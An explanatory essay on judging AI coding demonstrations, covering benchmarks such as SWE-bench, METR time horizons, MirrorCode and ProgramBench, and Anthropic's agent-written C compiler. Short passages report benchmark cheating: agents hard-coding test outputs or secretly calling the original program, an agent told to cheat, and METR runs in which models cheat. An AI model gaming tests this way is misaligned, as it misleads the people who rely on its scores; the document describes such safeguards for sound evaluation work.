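# What counts as a non-trivial demonstration of AI coding ability

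## What a coding demonstration is meant to show

A coding demonstration is a published result that someone offers as evidence that an AI system can do a certain kind of programming work. It may be a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks that testers run the same way on every system and score automatically. It may also be one large program, such as a compiler or a web browser, or a change to software that people already use. Critics often call a demonstration trivial, and its defenders often answer that the critics made their standard stricter after the system met it. Both can be right, because "trivial" has several meanings and the two sides often have different claims in mind.

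### A date-sorting function and a payroll system

Suppose a programmer needs a function (a short, named piece of a program that takes an input and returns an output) that sorts a list of dates, oldest first. The statement of what the function must do is its *specification*. Here the specification is one sentence of prose, but it can also be a set of tests or the behaviour of an existing program. The function takes perhaps five lines of code. The programmer can check it by running it on a few lists and looking at the output. If she writes those checks as small programs that run automatically and report pass or fail, she has a *test suite*.

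The same function could be part of a payroll system with several hundred thousand lines of code. That code, together with its tests and configuration files, is the system's *codebase*, and the place where programmers store it and its history is called a repository. The function sorts pay changes by the date they take effect, and the system applies them in that order, so the last one determines an employee's salary. A clerk enters a raise, notices a typing mistake and enters a correction with the same date. The employee gets the right salary if the function keeps entries with equal dates in the order they arrived, but sometimes gets the wrong one if it shuffles them. Both versions meet the specification, because "oldest first" doesn't define an order for equal dates, and both pass the test suite unless a test includes two equal dates.

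A programmer who wants to replace the old function sends the system's maintainers a *pull request*, a proposed change to the codebase that a maintainer accepts ("merges") or sends back. A careful maintainer runs the tests, reads the change and then considers problems the specification doesn't cover, such as whether another part of the system calls this function and expects the newest date first, or whether the January tax report will still come out the same. Something that worked before a change and fails after it is a *regression*, which in a payroll system can mean that people do not get paid.

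Most professional programming is more like working on a payroll system than writing a five-line function. In MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), the computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama complains that popular accounts reduce software engineering to the undergraduate exercise of implementing a little function from a specification. The article contrasts this with migrating millions of lines from COBOL to Java, finding bugs that appear only when parts of a program run at the same time, documenting decade-old code and reviewing other people's pull requests. A teacher quoted on Simon Willison's programming blog in 2023 similarly tells students that understanding the strange text on the screen is the easy part, and the hard part is "wrangling systemic complexity".

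A language model by itself only produces text. To work on the payroll codebase, it has to open files, run the tests and see the results. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop in which it can read files, execute commands and act on the results. The *harness*, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives the model tools, tests, instructions and repeated turns. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. The harness can affect the results a good deal. In an example from Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 23% of a benchmark's tasks in one harness and 33.2% in another.

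### Once, reliably, usefully

A demonstration directly establishes only that a particular system produced particular code under particular conditions. Those conditions include the model, the harness, the number of attempts, the quality of the specification and any human help. Readers usually want to conclude more broadly that the system can do that kind of work. The safety of that conclusion depends on how broadly they define the kind of work. A system that writes a correct date-sorting function can probably write other small functions to a clear specification, but the function is very little evidence that the system can maintain a payroll system.

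*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) asks experimenters to state which capability they are measuring and what a success would imply. It attributes much of the disagreement about recent demonstrations to experimenters not doing this. One of its examples is a C compiler written by Claude agents, which looked impressive compared with what agents could do before but poor compared with what a competent compiler engineer would produce.

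People often confuse the claims that a system did something once, that it does it reliably, and that it does it usefully, so it helps to separate them.

One success shows that something is possible, which is enough for some purposes. Kapoor and colleagues value such results as early warnings, because what an agent can do today under favourable conditions may soon be common. They also caution that when the chance of success is low, a single success is little evidence of how a typical attempt would go. If an experimenter ran an agent twenty times and published the one good run, the code would look the same as if the agent had succeeded on the first try.

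Reliability concerns what happens on the next attempt, and evaluators use two measures that are easy to confuse. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% success rate has about a 42% chance of succeeding on all of three attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three is about 98%. Over ten attempts, it has a chance above 99.9% of succeeding at least once and under 6% of succeeding every time. Because the same agent can score close to 100% or close to zero on the same task, a reported score is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

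Real agents vary in this way. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. They scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low across the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster. The tasks came from general assistance and simulated customer service, so the figures do not apply directly to programming. The same method can still be used to measure a coding agent's repeatability separately from its best performance.

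Usefulness depends on another person, who has to do something with the code. In *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of a set of real programming tasks (plus or minus 19 points). METR's reviewers then read a sample of the agent's pull requests to decide whether a maintainer could merge them as they stood. They judged the work more harshly, because code can pass the tests and still lack documentation or be brittle and hard to read. Kapoor and colleagues found a milder form of the problem when they had an agent build and publish a simple iPhone app. Apple approved the app, which is a real-world success of a sort, but its sound switch did nothing and its screenshots had visible formatting errors.

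How reliable a tool must be to be useful also depends on whether someone checks its output. A tool that gets the date-sorting function right three times in four may be quite useful to a programmer who can spot the bad attempt in a minute. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but unacceptable where nobody reviews its output before it takes effect.

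### How "trivial" has moved

In 2021, an AI model that could write a small function correctly was news. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. Each problem gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should do. A grading program then runs the model's code against an average of 7.7 tests. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main public store of code, which already contained solutions to many existing exercises.

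Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. GPT-3, a general language model of the time, solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one passing solution for 70.2%. To estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, the team generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the 200 all fail.

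The gap between 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred shows how uneven Codex's ability was across problems. If it had had a 28.8% chance on every problem, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them. Instead, it nearly always solved some problems and almost never solved others. Codex succeeded 90% of the time when asked to add one to every number in a list, 17% when asked to sum the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and 0.5% when asked to undo a simple scrambling of letters in groups of three. Even a 0.5% success rate gives about a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts, so any report of a result should include the number of attempts.

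Some of the successes on HumanEval were also false, because its original tests let wrong code through. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) re-scored models with stricter tests, and almost all of the scores fell.

By 2023, small functions were no longer hard for the best models. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead tested models on bug reports and feature requests from the real repositories of 12 popular Python projects, whose codebases averaged 438,000 lines. The best model tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of these tasks. Anthropic's guide reports that models went from 40% to over 80% within a year on SWE-bench Verified, a later, human-checked selection of the tasks. Brand and Denain pointed out how small the tasks were. Human annotators had rated 39% of the selection as "trivial changes" that would take an engineer who knew the codebase less than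 15 minutes.

In 2026, demonstrations of AI coding ability often involve a whole program. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours and for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks. The task is part of MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, relays their finding that leading models of a year earlier could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. In July 2026 the hardest MirrorCode tasks were still unsolved. In *Coding Evals*, a conference talk, the engineer Naman Jain (2025) describes the same progression from single lines of code to entire repositories.

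Defenders of AI coding can fairly point out that later results refuted the 2023 claim that a model could not repair real software. But a task that machines used to fail at can still be easy. The annotators compared the repairs with an engineer's working day, while people who celebrated the rising scores compared them with what the previous year's models could do. Both comparisons are legitimate, and a good deal of argument comes from people switching between them partway through.

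### Four meanings of "non-trivial"

Even with the comparison fixed, the word can refer to size, difficulty, novelty or usefulness.

*Size* is the easiest measure to report. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra*, a 2026 post on a forum for FreeBSD users, cites 437,000 lines of C++ in one hour as a sign of what the model can do when a software engineer uses it. The claim rests on the poster's own account. Even if it is accurate, the number of lines is weak evidence of ability, since a verbose program has more lines than a concise one that does the same job. Size is more informative when people write the code, because their time limits how much they can write. In SWE-bench Verified, repairs that annotators estimated would take under 15 minutes changed 5 lines on average, while those estimated at one to four hours changed 50. The relationship between length and effort is much weaker for a model that produces thousands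 of lines in minutes.

*Difficulty* is the skill or time a task demands, and evaluators usually express it in hours of skilled human work. These estimates are rough. Brand and Denain mention a small check in which METR had engineers carry out four repairs from the "under 15 minutes" group, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The top of Epoch AI's range for gotree is more than eight times the bottom. What is difficult for people may also differ from what is difficult for a model.

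*Novelty* depends on whether something like the program already exists. A payroll system may be large and laborious to write and still resemble thousands of others. AI systems add the complication of *contamination*, which means that a task's solution was in the model's training data. Epoch AI says that models have probably seen the original code of the programs they rebuild. It adds that they rebuilt several programs for which a screen found no signs of memorisation and failed on some for which it did, so memory alone does not explain the results.

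*Usefulness* is independent of size, difficulty and originality. A one-line fix that keeps pay changes with the same date in order is easy and unoriginal, but in some months it is the most valuable change anyone makes to the payroll system. A new web browser may be large and difficult to build but have no users.

People who judge AI coding ability tend to hold one of three views of the evidence. Some think the best evidence comes from controlled tests, with the same tasks and scoring for every system. Others give most weight to whole systems that agents build from scratch. A third group counts only software that people rely on.

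## The case for controlled tests

A report about a compiler that AI agents wrote usually leaves out which other programs the same agents could not build. People who prefer controlled tests think this makes any single program weak evidence, however impressive. In a benchmark, the tester chooses the tasks before running any system and reports the results on all of them. If an agent solves 110 of 200 tasks, the 90 failures count in its score.

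Having many tasks also limits the effect of luck. If a system solves a share p of n tasks, and the tasks are a fair sample of some kind of work, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is roughly how far the measured share tends to fall from the true one. For a score of 80%, it is 1.8 percentage points on 500 tasks and 8 points on 25 tasks. A single task gives no useful estimate.

Running every system under the same conditions lets a tester attribute a difference in scores to the models. The organisers of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests, keep a ranking in which every model works in the same small harness, mini-SWE-agent. But equal conditions can be hard to achieve. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because it refused some prompts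 or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The article gives a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs, so a score listed there for Fable 5 would have been little evidence of that model's ability.

Testers also fix the scoring rule before anyone sees a result, so they can't relax it to turn a near miss into a success, and critics can't tighten it after a success they didn't expect. This is probably the best argument for controlled tests, because so many disputes about AI coding come down to someone changing the standard partway through. A fixed, published rule also makes failures useful. If every system fails a task, next year's models can try it under the same rule, and a success will show improvement on that task.

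### From a bug report to a score

SWE-bench is a controlled test built from ordinary programming work. The original set has 2,294 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, a selection checked by humans, has 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that each task comes from an *issue* (a bug report or feature request) that the project's maintainers have already resolved.

Suppose the payroll system were one of these projects. A user files an issue reporting that salaries can be wrong when two pay changes have the same date. A maintainer fixes the sorting function and, in the same pull request, adds a test with two equal dates. To turn this into a task, the benchmark's makers restore the repository to its state just before the fix and give the agent the old code and the text of the issue. They withhold the maintainer's fix and the new test.

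The agent's answer is a *patch*, a list of lines to remove from the code and lines to add. The automated grader applies the patch, adds the tests from the maintainer's pull request and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group, such as the one with two equal dates, failed before the maintainer's fix and passed after it, so they check that the bug is gone. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so a failure there means that the agent's patch broke something that used to work. The agent resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

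Tests grade the patch, so nobody has to decide whether it looks right, and the agent can fix the bug quite differently from the maintainer. But tests only catch the failures they cover, so a patch that breaks an untested feature, such as a January tax report, may still count as a success.

The best models now solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, ahead of two models with 96.4% and 96.2%. The gap between first and third place is four of the 500 tasks, or about one standard error. Opus 5 averaged under ten minutes and $1.29 per task. OpenAI had by then stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark. It argued that gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data, and its own audit had found faulty tests.

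A supporter of controlled tests can accept all this and say that the tests should be harder. A benchmark of short repairs stops being informative once models can do nearly all of them.

### Time horizons

A score of 97% does not show how large a job a system could take on. With its *time horizon*, METR tries to express scores in a unit that means something outside the benchmark, the working time of a skilled person. METR runs an AI agent on tasks with known human completion times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to those times. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

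If a task takes a skilled person time t, and the agent's 50% horizon is h, the curve has the form

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

where p is the chance of success and β determines how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. Take an agent with h = 4 hours and β = 1. On a one-hour task its odds are 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance of success. On a 16-hour task the odds are 1 to 4, or 20%. Its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is only one, so anyone quoting a time horizon has to mention the success rate. The hours are also human hours. An agent with a four-hour horizon may finish such a task in ten minutes, or may run all night and fail.

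METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By its figures, the horizon doubled about every 89 days from 2024 onwards and about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. METR later corrected its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That version may not represent the final model well, because the UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap in ability between the two, according to the LessWrong essay *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*.

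METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite has few tasks that long, so once a model succeeds on most of them, the point where the curve crosses 50% lies at or beyond the edge of the data, and a few tasks can move it a long way. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a LessWrong post, complained about this, and a commenter who appears to work at METR largely agreed, saying that even the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what the suite could measure accurately. The figures also depend on how METR treats runs in which a model cheats.

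So time horizons are good evidence that the length of tasks models can complete grew very fast up to early 2026, but they are much less useful for comparing the strongest current models. METR needed longer tasks, and *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) records that it funded and helped build a set of them.

### Rebuilding a program without its source

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark in which agents have to rebuild 25 existing command-line programs from scratch. These programs take typed commands and print text, and they include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, interpreters (programs that run code in a programming language), and tools for cryptography and compression.

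The agent never sees the original program's source code. It has *execute-only* access, so it can run the program on any input and read the output but cannot open the program file. With a calendar program, for instance, it might request February 1900 to learn how the original handles leap years. It also gets the documentation and a set of example tests, and it can have its own version scored on those tests at any time. It has no internet access, so it cannot look up the source or download libraries that do part of the job.

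Epoch AI scores the result by running hundreds to thousands of tests per program. Some tests come from the original project's test suite, some come from real-world data, and some were generated with the help of language models. On each test, the new program must print exactly the same text as the original, including error messages. Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if it passes every test.

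If the agent knew every test, it could easily cheat exact matching by writing a table that pairs each input with the right output. Epoch AI therefore holds out 34% of the tests on average. An agent could also hide a call to the original program inside its own, so the grader copies the agent's code to a separate sandbox (an isolated computing environment) where the original doesn't exist. Epoch AI also told an agent to get a high score by cheating, and no attempt succeeded against the current setup. This test is a better safeguard than most benchmarks have, though it covers only the tricks the agent thought of.

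MirrorCode's budget is also unusually large. According to Epoch AI, many benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. In the main MirrorCode experiments, an attempt had no time limit and could use a billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or more on the largest programs. One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

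When the MirrorCode benchmark was released in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of it, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. All the models tested could reliably rebuild the small programs, but none could rebuild any of the large ones. When a model failed to rebuild a program, it typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. The MirrorCode team, quoted by Clark, think the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

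These percentages are less precise than they look. With 25 programs, a score of 56% has a standard error of about 10 points, if one treats the programs as a sample of all programs of this kind. Agents also wrote many of the programs in several languages, but those extra runs probably add less information than runs on new programs would, since a program that is hard to rebuild in one language is likely to be hard in another. Comparing the three models on the same programs removes some of the uncertainty, so their ranking is more reliable than the gaps between their scores.

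Epoch AI also maintains a leaderboard that excludes the small programs, leaving 15, and has each model write every program in two languages, one common (usually Go) and one rare (usually Ada). Models get three attempts at each of the 30 resulting tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Because the leaderboard uses a harder set of programs and a bigger budget, its scores are not comparable with the 56%.

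The best-known single result is still Opus 4.7's version of gotree, a toolkit with more than 40 commands, which took a measured 14 hours and $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks, but nobody reports timing one on the job. With 40-hour weeks, that estimate makes the agent between 6 and 49 times as fast as a person, a range too wide to support any exact claim about speed.

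Opus 4.7 also did not solve gotree by the benchmark's own rule, although Epoch AI writes in the main text that it "solved" the task. Epoch AI explains in a footnote that the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a rarely used command that changes date annotations. It considers the result near-perfect, and a biologist who wanted to use the toolkit would probably agree. But a fixed rule is useful partly because testers do not make exceptions for near misses, so the accurate claim is that Opus 4.7 came within one test of solving gotree.

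An all-or-nothing threshold also gets harder to meet as the number of tests grows. A program with a 99.9% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would pass all of 770 tests about 46% of the time and all of 2,001 tests only about 14% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they help explain how a model can pass more than 90% of the tests on a program that it officially failed.

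### The same model scores zero on ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) used almost the same idea as MirrorCode but got a very different result. It gave agents 200 programs to rebuild, including the SQLite database, the FFmpeg video converter and the PHP interpreter. As in MirrorCode, the agents could run the original program and read its documentation but not its code. None of the nine models fully rebuilt any of the programs. The best model, Opus 4.7, solved 56% of MirrorCode, but on ProgramBench it passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of the programs.

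| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Size of originals | gotree: about 16,000 lines | median 8,635 lines; range 212 to 2.7 million |
| Tests the agent can see | about two thirds | none |
| Limits per attempt | 1 billion tokens on most programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps, 6 hours |
| Cost with Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 per program on average |
| Programs solved by Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

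ProgramBench's programs may be harder, but the largest ones can't account for a score of zero. Models did score worst on FFmpeg, PHP and other complex systems, but half of the original programs have fewer than 8,635 lines, which makes them smaller than gotree, and the smallest has 212.

The difference in spending is a more promising explanation. Opus 4.7's work on gotree cost about 66 times as much as its work on an average ProgramBench program, and GPT 5.4's work cost only 33 cents per program. Yang and colleagues argue that their limits did not hold the models back, because in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs the agent submitted its program before it ran out of time or steps. Raising the limits alone would therefore have changed little, but the models may have stopped too early. GPT 5.4 typically stopped after about 17 commands, and a harness that made it continue might have produced better results.

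The visible tests may matter as much as the money. An agent working on MirrorCode can run the example tests, see that 40 of them fail and keep working. An agent working on ProgramBench has no such list, so it has to think of the cases itself, compare its program with the original and decide when it has tested enough. That could explain why so many runs ended early, although neither team tested the idea directly.

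A later experiment, in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), gives it some support. It ran ProgramBench with a lead agent that could hand work to other agents. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents earned a higher average reward than one agent alone, at three to seven times the cost. The experiment also varied which work the lead could hand over. When the helpers only explored the original program and made plans, and the lead wrote and checked all the code, the team did as well as one that shared every stage, at half the cost. Adding agents to write or check code soon stopped helping.

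A good part of the difficulty of ProgramBench seems to lie in finding out what the original program does. By contrast, Samway and colleagues found that extra agents were most useful for writing code on Commit0, a benchmark in which the agent starts with an outline of the code and a set of tests. Their teams also gained more on easy programs than on hard ones, which limits what one can expect from a bigger budget. A higher average reward doesn't necessarily mean that more programs pass every test.

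ProgramBench scores an agent on hundreds of tests it has never seen, most of them about details. Yang and colleagues argue that this is fair because the agent can discover any behaviour the tests require by running the original program with the same command. They audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the program's documentation. The tests also seem reasonably thorough. On a sample of 100 programs, they ran an average of 79.7% of the lines of the original code, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. The objection that an agent could not have known what was required therefore has little force against ProgramBench, but an agent that could in principle discover every detail still has to guess which ones the tests will check.

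Critics of MirrorCode make the opposite complaint, that its programs are too easy. A reader who commented on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argued that the programs are mostly collections of standard functions with little overall structure, so an agent can split them into small pieces that language models handle well. This is partly true of gotree, since its 40 commands can be treated partly as separate jobs. It is less true of an interpreter, whose parts depend heavily on one another. The reader also correctly pointed out that the 56% came mainly from the simplest programs. Models may also have seen the original programs in training, which Epoch AI screened for but could not rule out.

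On 12 May 2026, six days after the date on the ProgramBench paper, one of its main authors reported the first full solution to a task in the benchmark. According to Lieret (2026), *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, GPT-5.5 solved the same task at two settings, once in C and once in Python. In August, The Innermost Loop's newsletter *Welcome to August 13, 2026* (2026) claimed that Claude Opus 5 had fully rebuilt nine of the programs, including SQLite and FFmpeg. This claim is second-hand and needs confirmation. If it is correct, the model solved 4.5% of the benchmark, including the two programs that people most often cited as out of reach.

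The two benchmarks' results for Opus 4.7 can both be correct. The model could rebuild many small and medium-sized programs exactly when it had a large budget and most of the tests, but it submitted incomplete programs when it had a few dollars and no tests to work towards. Supporters of controlled tests can fairly say that this disagreement counts in their favour, because outsiders can investigate it in a way they couldn't with a single program and a blog post about how it was made. Both teams published their rules, so outsiders could see where the set-ups differ and, as Samway and colleagues did, change one feature at a time to find out its effect.

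### When nobody has written down the right answer

Testers can score a task automatically only if they can state exactly what counts as correct. Critics object that this leaves out a large part of programming. In the payroll system, nobody had decided what should happen to two pay changes with the same date until an employee got the wrong salary. Someone had to notice the problem, ask the payroll office what it wanted and choose a rule. In a MirrorCode task, the original program would already contain the rule, and the agent would only have to reproduce it. The reader who criticised MirrorCode made much the same point by calling access to the original program, its documentation and test examples an "ideal setup".

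Supporters can point out that exact-match tests closely resemble some kinds of real programming work. A company that replaces an old COBOL system, for example, often wants the new one to behave exactly like the old one, and its programmers can run the two side by side and compare the output.

Supporters of controlled tests can also point out that failures on them are evidence about less tidy work. If an agent can't rebuild a large program when it can check every detail against the original, there is little reason to expect it to build a comparable program from a vague request. The failures on the large MirrorCode programs that no model could rebuild in June 2026 were therefore evidence about messier projects too, at least for the models and budgets in that experiment.

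Testers can also loosen the specification. SWE-bench tasks start from an issue in a user's own words, and ProgramBench leaves the agent to work out most of the specification. In ProjDevBench, another 2026 benchmark, agents start from written project requirements, and a language model reviews their code in addition to the automatic tests. But the looser the specification, the harder the score is to trust. A hidden test may reject code that follows a sensible reading of a vague issue, and a language model's review is an opinion that someone has to check.

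Successes are harder to generalize from than failures. Concluding from success on gotree that an agent could design a new bioinformatics toolkit requires assuming that deciding what the toolkit should do is the easy part. An exact-match test can't support that assumption, because the original program's developers had already made those decisions.

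## The case for building whole systems

People who want agents to build whole systems think controlled tests miss the hardest part of building large programs, which is making the components work together. In the payroll system, the sorting function and the January tax report might each pass their own tests but produce wrong tax figures together, because they expect the dates in opposite orders. An agent that builds the entire system has to prevent or fix many such mismatches before the program works.

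A compiler is a good example. It translates a program from a language that people write, such as C, into instructions for a processor. The first stages split the text into symbols and work out its structure, later ones simplify the program, and the last ones choose the instructions. An error at any stage can produce a program that runs but gives wrong answers. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the widely used C compiler Clang, calls an AI-built compiler a milestone because the agents kept one design coherent across many subsystems, whereas earlier tools were mainly good at functions and short scripts.

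Supporters also value finished code because anyone can inspect it, and an expert can look for faults that nobody thought to test for. If a project is too large for the agents to finish, the point where they get stuck is evidence about their limits. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) quotes Bill Chen, an OpenAI engineer, who considers the length of a task that a system can finish coherently on its own a very good sign of how general the system is.

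### Sixteen agents and one compiler

The best-documented project of this kind is a C compiler that Anthropic published in February 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, asked 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler in Rust that could compile Linux. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access, and they wrote about 100,000 lines of code using only Rust's standard library.

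The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, about 1,400 for every line of the final program. Most of what they wrote must therefore have been reasoning, commands, notes and code that they later replaced.

The harness was simple. Each agent worked in its own sandbox on its own copy of the code. When a session ended, the harness started another with the same instructions to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of the work and continue until the result was perfect. Each session began with no memory of the last, so the agents kept progress files and descriptions of the code for later sessions.

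No agent was in charge, and each claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another task. Agents usually took what seemed the most obvious next problem. Carlini gave some of them ongoing jobs, such as merging duplicated code, making the compiler faster, improving its output, criticising the design and writing documentation.

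The 16 agents worked well in parallel while there were hundreds of failing tests, because each could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of its test suite, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. When they moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all 16 got stuck on the same bug. Each fixed it in its own way and overwrote the others' changes.

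### Finding one bad file among thousands

Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by using an *oracle*, a trusted program whose output can be compared with the new program's output. His oracle was GCC, a C compiler in development since 1987. Linux is made up of many separate C files, and a working kernel can be built from files compiled by different compilers. The harness therefore had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the new compiler had compiled at least one of its files incorrectly; otherwise, those files were fine.

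The agent could then narrow the search by giving some of the suspect files back to GCC. Suppose the kernel fails when the new compiler handles 256 files, and only one of them is faulty. The agent gives 128 files back to GCC and tries again. If the kernel now works, the faulty file is among those 128. Otherwise, it is in the other half. Eight rounds of halving will find it. Agents that start from different random groups tend to find different faults, so they can work at the same time.

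Sometimes the kernel worked when the new compiler handled either of two files and GCC compiled the rest, but failed when the new compiler handled both. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), one developer's test of the compiler, counted 2,844 C files in a standard configuration of Linux 6.9, which makes about four million pairs, too many to check individually. The compiler project instead used *delta debugging*, which keeps removing files from a failing group as long as the failure persists, until only the files that cause it remain. Supporters of whole systems have such faults in mind, since no test of a single file would have revealed them.

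### What the compiler could do

Carlini reports that the compiler builds a copy of Linux 6.9 that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video converter FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the GCC torture test, a collection of difficult C programs.

Carlini also lists the compiler's limits. An x86 machine starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took more than 60, so GCC compiles this stage instead. The agents also wrote an assembler and a linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, but both still had bugs, and he used GCC's versions in his demonstration video. The programs the new compiler produced were less efficient than GCC's with all of GCC's optimisations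 turned off. Some projects didn't compile.

Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix these limitations but mostly failed, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking code that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

Carlini had given earlier models the same task, so his results together are much better evidence of progress than a single project normally is. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux.

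Some of the difference between Opus 4.5's and Opus 4.6's results may come from Carlini's work rather than the models, though. A reply on the comp.compilers newsgroup, *Re: Analysis on Anthropic's LLM generated C compiler* (2026), points out that his instructions presumably drew on what he had learned from the previous attempts. He put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment, so later models may also have had better support.

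### What outsiders found in the code

Anthropic published the code and its history, so several people who know compilers could check the result. Derek Jones, who has written industrial compilers and a sentence-by-sentence study of the C standard, read the source for a few hours and tested the compiler on obscure examples from his book. He concluded that the compiler is "certainly non-trivial" (*Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, Shape of Code, 2026). It handled complex numbers, awkward rules about where names apply and other rarely used features. He had suspected that the well-organised code was copied from existing compilers, but he searched for a selection of its comments and found no matches.

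Jones also found a serious weakness in the compiler, which accepted many of the invalid programs that a C compiler has to reject, such as one that does arithmetic on an entire record instead of a number. He thinks this is because models train on public code, which has mostly compiled successfully and so contains few such errors. In a shorter summary, *An LLM generated C compiler*, Jones adds that at least one optimisation does nothing in his tests, although the compiler contains code meant to perform it.

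John Regehr's research group makes tools that test compilers with random programs to find *miscompilations*, cases in which a compiler accepts a valid program and silently produces one that behaves wrongly. In an earlier test by someone else, Claude's compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, two of the group's tools. Regehr (2026) then ran YARPGen himself, reduced each failure to a few lines and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the bug. Most of the bugs were elementary mistakes in converting between whole numbers of different sizes, or between numbers that can be negative and numbers that can't.

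After 11 fixes, the compiler miscompiled none of about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and none of about 200,000 Csmith programs. Csmith served as a rough held-out test because Regehr hadn't used it to find the bugs. A compiler that miscompiled more than about 1.5 programs in 100,000 would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through either set without an error.

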